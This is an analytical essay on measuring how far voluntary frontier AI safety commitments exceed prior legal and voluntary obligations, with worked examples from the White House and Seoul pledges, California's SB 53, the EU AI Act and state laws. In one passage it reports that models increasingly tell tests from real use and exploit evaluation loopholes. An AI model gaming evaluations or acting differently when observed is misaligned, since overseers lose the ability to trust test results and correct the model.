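# Measuring how far voluntary frontier AI safety commitments exceed prior obligations

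## Voluntary commitments, prior obligations and the gap between them

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise that an AI developer makes without being legally required to make it. "Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Since 2023, the companies that build these models have promised several governments to test the models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and publish information about them. Over the same period, the European Union and several US states have begun to require some of these measures by law.

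A developer can commit to something it already has to do. A prior obligation is anything a developer must already do when it makes a commitment, whether under a law or its own earlier undertaking. The excess is the part of the commitment that goes beyond prior obligations. A pledge to test models before release is entirely excess if the developer had no prior obligation to test them, and has no excess if a statute already required the same tests.

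### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. The companies undertook to:

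- "red-team" their models, which means having people inside and outside the company attack them in search of dangerous abilities and failures;
- work towards sharing information about risks with governments and with each other;
- invest in security for unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need in order to run a copy;
- reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
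- develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, and on suitable and unsuitable uses;
- give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
- develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The red-teaming commitment is more detailed than most of the others. It covers all major public releases of new models within scope and calls for independent experts. It also lists the subjects testers should attend to: biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools and control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal harms such as discrimination.

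The scope clause narrows these commitments. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. A new model that only equalled GPT-4 was therefore out of scope. The clause also leaves open whether "current" refers to the date of signature or the date of each release. If it refers to the date of each release, the red-teaming commitment would never apply to a company whose models always trailed the frontier.

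Eight more companies signed in September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The document they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), keeps the same eight items but changes the scope to models more powerful than the most advanced one the signing company itself had produced. Cohere's next flagship could therefore be covered even if it were weaker than GPT-4. Apple joined in July 2024, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) records, which brought the total to sixteen.

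The signatories intended the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. The commitments should therefore exceed the law by less and less as legislation arrives, until they no longer exceed it at all.

### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of pledges. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen signatories. Nine, the original seven plus Cohere and IBM, had already signed the White House commitments. The newcomers were Mistral AI, xAI, Zhipu.ai, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments,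 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, sets three outcomes: developers manage risks effectively, they are accountable for doing so, and outsiders can see how they do it. Under the first, the companies promise to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds. If they cannot, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Under the second, they commit to clear internal roles and sufficient resources. Under the third, they commit to making information about all of this public, with exceptions for security and sensitive commercial information.

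The same document also contains a paragraph in which the companies affirm eight "current best practices", which are the eight White House items in almost the same words. For the nine companies that had signed the White House list, most of that paragraph was therefore repetition. However, the Seoul text defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, which brought models that only equalled the leaders into scope, but it narrows red-teaming to "severe and novel threats". For the other seven signatories, including xAI and Mistral, the whole paragraph went beyond anything they had promised the White House.

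The companies were to show how they had met the Seoul commitments by publishing a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The UK government had described the idea in 2023 in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Under this approach, a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each one, and is prepared to pause if the safeguards are not in place. For example, a developer might decide that a model able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon needs stronger protection against misuse and theft, and then test each new model for signs of that ability.

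*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) identifies three signatories that had such documents before Seoul: Anthropic with its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. The British press release allowed for these by stating that the companies would each publish a framework "where they have not done so already". The practice then spread, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, though they add that most risk management remains voluntary.

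### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Testing a model before release is a convenient example because nearly every commitment mentions it. Four things can vary separately: the testing a developer is already obliged to do, the testing it now promises, the testing it carries out, and how much that testing reduces the risk to the public.

Excess is the promise minus the baseline, that is, minus the state of affairs against which one compares the new commitment. Promise-keeping compares conduct with the promise. Adequacy compares either the promise or the conduct with an ideal standard of risk management. Suppose one can break pre-release testing into separate parts of equal weight, such as internal tests for biological misuse, tests by outsiders, and publication of the results. Let B be the set of parts in the baseline, P the parts promised, C the parts carried out, and I the parts that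 an ideal programme would contain. Then:

- excess = P \ B, the parts that are in the promise and not in the baseline;
- promise-keeping = |P ∩ C| / |P|, the share of the promised parts that the developer carries out;
- adequacy = |P ∩ I| / |I| for the promise, or |C ∩ I| / |I| for the conduct.

Four invented developers show how far the results can diverge. The ideal programme has ten parts, including every part in the table.

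| Developer | Already owes | Promises | Carries out | Excess | Promise-keeping | Adequacy of promise | Adequacy of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 parts | the same 4 | those 4 | 0 parts | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | none | 6 parts | none | 6 parts | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 3 | 9 parts | the same 9 | those 9 | 0 parts | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | none | 1 part | that one | 1 part | 100% | 10% | 10% |

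Developer 3 has the best testing programme of the four, although its commitment adds nothing to its prior obligations. Developer 2 runs no tests, although its commitment exceeds its prior obligations by the most. Developer 4 fulfils its whole commitment, none of which was already required, but this amounts to only one of the ten tests.

Something close to the first two rows happened after Seoul. For Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the promise to publish a framework had little excess, since each already had one. It mainly added a public undertaking to governments and some requirements on content. The promise was far more demanding for Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, which are not listed among the earlier publishers. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a later index by the research non-profit METR, lists all three as having agreed to the commitments but not yet published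 a framework. The index is undated, but it already includes the frameworks of Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. A score for keeping this promise would put Anthropic, Google and OpenAI well ahead of the other three signatories, while a score for excess would reverse the order.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British AI Safety Institute the agreed access.

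The fall in risk does not follow from any of the other three quantities. A test reduces risk only if it detects a danger and the developer acts on the result. This sometimes happens. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. But they also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. A developer could therefore keep its promise by running the same tests in 2026 as in 2023, but learn less from them.

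### Which baseline to subtract

The size of the excess depends on the choice of baseline, and there are four candidates:

- The legal baseline is what binding law already requires of the developer on a stated date.
- The developer's earlier undertakings are the promises that it has already made in public.
- The existing-practice baseline is what the developer already did before the commitment, whether or not anything required it.
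- The counterfactual baseline is what the developer would have done later had it made no commitment.

Suppose a company has red-teamed every model for years without telling anyone, and now promises to continue. The promise is entirely new relative to the law and the company's earlier undertakings, but it adds nothing to existing practice. It may still add something relative to the counterfactual, if the company would otherwise have cut the testing budget under pressure from a rival. All four answers can be correct, so a figure for excess means little without knowing which baseline was used.

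The baseline also needs a date, because obligations can be removed as well as added. In January 2025, Executive Order 14179 revoked federal AI safety requirements that the previous US administration had established (*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, 2026). The White House commitments stayed in place, as Wang and colleagues note. Where those commitments had overlapped with the revoked requirements, they now exceeded federal law by more, although no company had promised anything new. Companies also revise their earlier undertakings unilaterally. A developer that drops a promise and later makes it again would appear to have added something unless the baseline includes the dropped promise.

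### Why legislators need the measure

Governments that secure pledges usually present them as a step towards legislation. The July 2023 White House text calls the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the same point in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Legislators then have to decide which practices to require by law, and when.

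In his newsletter essay *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Peter Wildeford argues for patience in regulating AI because rules for a technology that regulators poorly understand can easily go wrong, and a voluntary trial shows whether a practice works before legislators write it into law. He compares this with aviation, where airlines adopted safety standards through their industry associations before regulators built on them. But he also notes that a company can drop a pledge at any time with minimal immediate repercussions, and that a company that keeps an expensive promise may lose ground to one that does not.

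The case for delaying legislation depends partly on how far a pledge exceeds existing practice and law. If a pledge on pre-release testing goes beyond what companies already do, it is a trial, and a legislator has some reason to wait for the results. If it only describes existing practice, there is little left to try out, and a statute would require little change from the signatories. The statute's value would be in preventing them from abandoning the practice and in covering developers that never signed. A pledge that requires nothing beyond existing law is a poor reason to postpone a bill.

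A pledge that does not exceed prior obligations may still have value. Wildeford points out that courts judging negligence often look at what similar companies typically do. Sixteen developers that jointly affirm a practice may therefore raise the standard of reasonable care for the whole industry, even if each of them had followed the practice for years. However, Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing.

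### What the published indices measure

No published index appears to measure directly how far voluntary commitments exceed prior obligations. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses adequacy, scoring the frameworks of twelve developers against a demanding standard. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median. A framework could score highly on this scale by restating what the law requires.

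The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) rates how well 24 countries have prepared to govern advanced AI, using 22 indicators and public information up to the end of August 2026. It could help describe a country's legal baseline, but it contains no developer commitments to compare with that baseline.

Wang and colleagues come nearest, because they start from the text of a commitment. They divide the eight White House items into 30 yes-or-no indicators and look for public evidence that each of the sixteen signatories satisfied them by the end of 2024. This measures only the promise-keeping that companies disclose. Their automated search, which supplemented a manual one, covered what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", a date about six months before anyone signed. The method can therefore credit a company for something it did before making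 the commitment. They recognise this limitation and recommend that signatories publish a report on what they did for each item, for example six months after a commitment, so that readers can tell whether the companies changed their behaviour relative to what they might have done anyway.

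## What the law already requires

Statutes and voluntary commitments rarely use the same terms, so they cannot be compared directly. The first step is to break each legal duty into parts and look for the same parts in the commitment. Seven parts are enough for the AI safety laws passed so far: who must comply, what triggers the duty, what action it requires, what counts as success, who receives the result, the deadline, and the penalty for failure.

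A promise can exceed the law in one respect and match it in the rest. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. A developer that promises to report within five days exceeds the law only on the deadline. If it promised to report within 30 days, its excess would be zero rather than negative, because the 15-day limit would still apply.

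### A worked example: the framework duty in SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It concerns "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

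According to the California Legislature's own summary, large developers must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for these risks. The duty divides as follows:

| Part | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates |
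| Trigger | Meeting that definition, whether or not the developer releases a model |
| Action | Write, publish and follow a framework that describes the developer's approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security of model weights and risks from internal use |
| Success | The framework addresses every subject and the developer follows it; the law sets no maximum level of risk |
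| Who receives the result | The public, through the developer's website, with redactions for trade secrets and security |
| Deadline | From 1 January 2026, with a review at least once a year; the developer must publish any material change, and its reasons, within 30 days |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, in a case brought by the state's Attorney General |

Besides failure to publish, the penalty applies when a developer fails to comply with its own framework, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The statute sets the subjects the framework must cover, and the developer is bound by what it writes about them.

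When the companies signed the Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework in May 2024, SB 53 did not exist, so the whole promise exceeded Californian law. If a large developer signed the same text in December 2026, the law would already require it to publish a framework with thresholds and an account of its internal governance. The commitment would exceed the law mainly by its promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if the developer could not keep the risks below its thresholds. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy, but leaves the decision to the developer. For a signatory with revenue of $100 million, the whole promise would still exceed Californian law, because the framework duty does not apply to it.

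The baseline also has to come from the enacted text, since bills change a great deal before they pass. The final amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They also replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to another California Legislature analysis. An earlier draft would have required audits from 2030, according to the committee's analysis at the time, but the enacted law does not require them. Using that draft as the baseline would mean counting a promise to commission audits as a legal duty.

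### Duties in force and duties still to come

As of December 2026, two of the main laws on frontier models are in force, one in the EU and one in California. Two more have passed but have not yet taken effect.

| Law or code | Main duties | Who must comply | Position in December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from attack and theft | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | In force since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
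| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Adopt and follow a framework, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model | Developers that sign it | Open to signature since mid-2025 | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; the framework duty applies only above $500 million in revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
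| New York RAISE Act | Close to SB 53, but with incident reports due within 72 hours | Close to SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Close to SB 53, plus an annual independent audit | Close to SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's training-compute threshold is a tenth of California's, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is presumed to fall under the EU's stricter rules but is outside SB 53. Below the systemic-risk level, the AI Act has lighter requirements: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance with the Act. Two models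 from one company can therefore have different legal baselines on the same day.

The state laws are similar by design. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a common template that began with California. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out differently. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, because she thought the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail. The amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The amended act also lets a new state office make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so New York's baseline could rise after 2027 without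 another statute.

If a company is subject to several of these laws, the baseline should contain each required action once, in its strictest version. For a developer already covered by SB 53, New York's framework duty adds almost nothing, but the baseline should use New York's 72-hour reporting deadline instead of California's 15 days for incidents that both laws cover. Federal rules could later overlap in the same way. Illinois will let developers satisfy some state duties by complying with federal requirements that a state agency has designated as equivalent or stricter, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

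The baseline should exclude practices that the law only encourages. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the Illinois law encourages developers to match or surpass industry best practice in their disclosures but does not require it. A pledge to match best practice would therefore exceed the law's requirements.

The audit requirement is Illinois's largest addition. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance, a duty with no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

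Law firms disagree about when some of the other Illinois duties begin. Wilson Sonsini gives 1 January 2028 for both the framework provisions and the audits. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), which appeared before the governor signed the bill, instead groups transparency reporting with the audits. The disagreement does not affect a baseline for December 2026, which precedes both possible start dates. A baseline for 2027 has to follow the Act itself, and a scorer who finds the Act ambiguous should calculate the excess under both readings. The two results would differ little for companies that SB 53 already covers.

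California legislators have also considered bills on auditing separately from SB 53. The 2025 versions of AB 1405 and SB 813 would have, respectively, required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the state recognise private bodies that certify developers who volunteer. Neither version required developers to commission an audit. Such rules might make a promised audit more trustworthy, but the promise would still exceed what the law requires. They therefore belong in a developer's baseline only if the final text places a duty on the developer.

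### Companies with two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish one document for regulators and another that describes their own policy. Anthropic's are the Frontier Compliance Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's are the Frontier Governance Framework and the Preparedness Framework. Counting what appears only in the policy document seems like an easy way to measure how far each company exceeds the law, and the companies' descriptions encourage this. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy, even where it "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. When it published its governance framework in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) likewise said that the Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements.

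OpenAI's voluntary framework defines severe harm more narrowly than its legal one, so on this clause it does not exceed prior obligations. The legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The April 2025 edition of the voluntary *Preparedness Framework* counted harm as severe only if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 200 people would meet the first definition but not the second.

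The Preparedness Framework, however, exceeds the law in the range of models it can cover. The governance framework applies to models that meet the legal definitions, which depend partly on computing power. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds, so it can cover a small model with dangerous abilities even when neither California nor EU law would.

Anthropic's voluntary policy also adds a capability threshold for automated research, but its threshold table omits some threats that the compliance framework covers. Anthropic's description of the compliance framework lists cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AI sabotage and loss of control. The table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and the automation of research in important fields such as AI itself,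 but not cyber offence or nuclear weapons. The Responsible Scaling Policy also uses "catastrophe" in its ordinary sense, with existential threats as an example, while the compliance documents use SB 53's numerical definition.

These comparisons can identify commitments that may exceed the law, but the difference between the documents doesn't fairly measure the excess, partly because a compliance document differs from the law itself. OpenAI's includes three-level scales that the company designed for cyber, biological and other abilities, since SB 53 lets each developer choose its thresholds. Its example of severe harm refers to 50 fatalities, whereas the statute also counts serious injuries. A scorer who used the document as the legal baseline would count some of OpenAI's choices as legal requirements and could miss some of what California requires.

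The developer also decides what goes into each document. If it moved a demanding test from its compliance framework to its voluntary policy, the difference between the documents would grow by one clause, although the developer had promised nothing new. California could also no longer penalise it under the compliance framework for skipping the test. The label "voluntary" does not reliably show which commitments go beyond the law, because Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* web page, which collects its pledges, includes its compliance framework.

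METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests a better method. It is a sample framework for an imaginary developer, with each passage marked as coming from the EU Code or AI Act, from SB 53, or from neither. One could mark a real company's voluntary policy the same way, clause by clause, and compare it directly with the statutes. Passages that come from neither source might exceed the company's prior obligations.

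In its policy, for example, Anthropic says it will commission an outside review roughly once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties but does not require it to hire any, so the review exceeds California law in December 2026. From 2028, Illinois will require an annual independent audit of compliance, which would remove much of the excess. The review could still go beyond the audit if it covers procedures that appear only in the voluntary policy.

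### When a promise and a legal duty overlap

Signing the EU Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers use the Code to comply with binding law. It makes some of the AI Act's general duties more specific. Until formal technical standards exist, signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and developers that do not sign must do so by other adequate means.

The Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's life, for example, but does not say how often. Under METR's specimen, which draws mainly on the Code, the developer repeats its full assessment of its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions. If the EU's AI Office would require a similar interval of every developer, committing to six months adds nothing to the Act. If it would accept an annual assessment from a developer that had not signed the Code,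 the shorter interval is excess. Until enforcement shows which is the case, the score should be a range from zero to one part. Later pledges by a company that signed the Code avoid this uncertainty, because the Code is by then one of the company's earlier undertakings.

The Code also contains an open-ended standard that is harder to subtract. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code, as quoted by METR, defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Read literally, this standard might already require a signatory to adopt a better safeguard if it discovered one, and no safety promise could exceed the Code. Subtracting the Code's specific measures and reporting the open-ended standard separately is more practical, but it may overstate the excess if regulators later interpret the standard strictly.

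A legal duty in one place can change what a company does everywhere. OpenAI uses the same governance framework for compliance in California and the EU, although different OpenAI companies are responsible in each, and the framework is publicly available on its website. If OpenAI now promised a country with no AI law that it would publish this framework, the promise would exceed that country's law but change nothing in practice. A report on the promise should therefore state how far it exceeds the law of the country that receives it and, separately, how far it exceeds everything the developer must already do anywhere.

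A company can still exceed its prior obligations by extending a local duty to other places. For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI commits to updating its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. A promise to do the same for a model sold only in the United States would go beyond both existing practice and existing law.

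Some promises become enforceable once a company makes them. SB 53, for example, penalises a developer for breaking its own compliance framework. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban could also apply to a voluntary policy, for example if a company claimed to be running tests it had stopped.

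Consumer-protection law may also apply to published commitments. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, and it has long used this power against companies that broke their published privacy policies. It must show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions. A claim such as "We test every model for biological misuse before release" is specific enough to mislead someone if it is false. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", which makes it difficult to argue that missing one deceived anyone.

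A promise to do more than the law already requires counts as excess on the date the developer makes it, even if a regulator could enforce it the next day. Counting it again each year would credit the developer repeatedly for a single decision.

Developers can still withdraw enforceable promises, although SB 53 makes it harder to do so quietly. Anthropic argued that the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices once models became more capable or competition increased. In February 2026, the month after this part of the law took effect, Anthropic publicly dropped the commitment to pause from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, as *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains. SB 53 would also allow a company to remove a similar promise from its compliance framework if it published the change and a justification within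 30 days.

The repeal of federal requirements in January 2025 raised the measured excess without any new promise. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had directed the US Commerce Department to make developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations report their red-teaming results. A developer might have promised to red-team its models, share the results with the federal government and publish a summary. While the reporting duty applied, only the red-teaming and the published summary exceeded it, but after the repeal, sharing the results also counted as excess.

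One can separate the two causes by changing one thing at a time. Let P₁ and B₁ be the promise and baseline at the earlier date, and P₂ and B₂ those at the later date. The change in excess is the sum of:

- the effect of the promise: |P₂ \ B₁| − |P₁ \ B₁|;
- the effect of the law: |P₂ \ B₂| − |P₂ \ B₁|.

In the example, the first is 2 − 2 = 0 and the second is 3 − 2 = 1. The developer gets no credit for the repeal, although its promise now matters more because nothing else commits it to sharing the results. A strict scorer might record a smaller effect, because the department proposed a quarterly reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalised it.

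### A framework law without a minimum standard

SB 53 may seem an odd baseline because it sets no minimum quality for the frameworks it requires. For example, a developer has to describe its approach to using outside assessors. OpenAI's governance framework says that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". This describes an approach, but it would allow OpenAI to release a model without consulting any outside experts. If a document that promises so little can satisfy the statute, treating "has a safety framework" as a legal requirement could make the law look far more demanding than it is.

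*California SB 53* (2025) sets no minimum safety standard. One of its findings states that the aim is more transparency and that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. The statute does create duties that are new to Californian law. Developers must publish a document on specified subjects, review it regularly, give reasons for changes, and comply with whatever it contains. These duties belong in the baseline, but a particular risk threshold or number of outside tests belongs there only if some other law requires it. The lack of a minimum standard is a serious criticism of SB 53 as safety policy. For measurement, it only means that more of a demanding promise counts as exceeding the statute.

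Developers who write stronger frameworks acquire stronger obligations, which complicates the measurement. Suppose developer A's compliance framework requires outside testing of every major model, while developer B's only allows for it. Both then pledge to a government that outsiders will test every major model. The two pledges exceed the text of SB 53 by the same amount, but A's adds nothing to its existing obligations, while B's adds a great deal. Comparing pledges with existing obligations correctly measures what is new, but a ranking based on that comparison would reward B for having promised less in the past. It would also give developers another reason to keep their compliance frameworks vague, since California can already fine them for breaking a precise promise. A score should therefore give both the excess over the statute alone and the excess over the statute and the developer's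 own framework together.

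## Existing practice and what would have happened anyway

A commitment can go beyond every law and earlier commitment without changing what the company does, because companies do many things that nobody requires. For example, a company might test for biological misuse because customers ask about it or because it fears lawsuits.

Subtracting existing practice corrects for this only up to the date of the promise. A developer that has tested more of its models each year would probably have tested more the next year even without the promise, and the counterfactual baseline includes that improvement. Nobody can observe this baseline, so a scorer has to estimate it.

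### When high compliance shows little

Political scientists met the same problem with treaties. In the early 1990s a group of scholars reported that states generally keep their treaties, although other states rarely punish them for breaking one. They put most breaches down to unclear wording, limited capacity or social and economic change, and concluded that transparency, practical help and better ways of settling disputes work better than sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion. Their argument runs as follows:

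1. States choose which treaties to make, and they rarely put much effort into negotiating one that they expect members to keep breaking.
2. Most treaties therefore require only a modest departure from what states would have done without them.
3. A state gains little by breaking such a treaty, so the treaty needs little enforcement.
4. High compliance is therefore what one would observe even if states would break a demanding treaty as soon as it suited them.
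5. The compliance record cannot show that demanding treaties would hold without enforcement.

They illustrate this with a story about a school-board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that has not. The orchestras in both districts make about the same number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces, so she can't judge the effect of rehearsals by counting mistakes unless she also knows how hard the music was.

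Downs and colleagues call the treaty counterpart of musical difficulty "depth of cooperation". Ideally, depth would be the share of all the available benefits of cooperation that a treaty captures. Since that is very hard to measure, they instead use how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. This is the same as excess over the counterfactual baseline, and it is separate from how precise or binding the wording is.

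A model of a tariff agreement supports the third step. Two states each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the agreement. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including how much each state values the future.

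The second step is empirical, and the evidence for it is good but not uniform. The SALT II arms treaty limited launchers and bombers but let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent, which fitted both sides' existing plans. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol came before states ratified it. But the strategic arms reduction talks at the end of the Cold War produced a 40 per cent cut in the warheads they covered, with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept that this was a large change from earlier behaviour, but doubt that earlier behaviour was still a useful guide, because the Soviet political system behind it no longer existed.

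The first step of the argument applies at least as strongly to AI companies, which can decline to sign a voluntary commitment or ask for softer wording. A company that keeps every promise may therefore have promised only what it was going to do anyway, or it may have kept demanding promises. A promise-keeping score cannot distinguish the two cases, so a scorer needs a separate estimate of what the company would have done without the commitment.

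The main objection is that a shallow first agreement can lead to harder requirements later, because it gives the parties a forum, a shared vocabulary and some experience of each other's conduct. Its excess might be close to zero when measured on the day of signature, even though it makes those later requirements possible.

Downs and colleagues reply that where agreements did deepen, enforcement also grew. Under the old world trade rules, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members used sanctions only once. When states agreed on much larger cuts in trade barriers, they also created the World Trade Organization, which authorises retaliation unless every member objects. The European Union likewise gained stronger courts as it integrated further.

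Developments in AI since 2024 are consistent with both positions. The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, and by 2026 California could fine large developers for failing to follow theirs. The requirement deepened, but it did so by gaining a penalty. It is also unclear whether legislators needed the Seoul promise to write the statute. A scorer should therefore assess each later version of a commitment separately and not credit the 2024 promise with what a later statute added.

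### A promise worth five points, or none

Suppose a developer fully tests 80 per cent of its releases, meaning that it runs every test in its programme before release. No law or earlier promise requires this. The developer now promises to fully test 85 per cent, which it would have reached next year anyway because it had already hired the staff.

| Baseline | Share of releases fully tested | Excess of the 85% promise |
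|---|---|---|
| Law and earlier promises | 0% | 85 points |
| Existing practice | 80% | 5 points |
| Counterfactual | 85% | 0 points |

An outsider wouldn't know about the new staff. Downs and colleagues suggest two substitutes for the missing counterfactual, both of which they call crude: what the parties were doing when they signed, and a forecast based on the yearly rate of change before then. Here the developer was testing 80 per cent of its releases when it signed, which gives an excess of 5 points. If it had tested 70 per cent two years earlier and 75 per cent the year before, the forecast would be 85 per cent and the excess would be zero.

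Trends can also mislead in the other direction. A rival's launch might have pushed the developer to cut its testing to 70 per cent, in which case the promise to test 85 per cent added 15 points. Since nobody knows this in advance, an assessor can weight each possibility by its probability. If there were an 80 per cent chance of reaching 85 per cent anyway and a 20 per cent chance of falling to 60 per cent, the expected excess would be 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 25 = 5 points. All of that excess would come from the case in which testing would otherwise have fallen. The promise would add nothing if the developer dropped it under the same pressure that made it want to test less. Developers do drop such promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it withdrew its commitment to pause.

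### Finding out what companies already do

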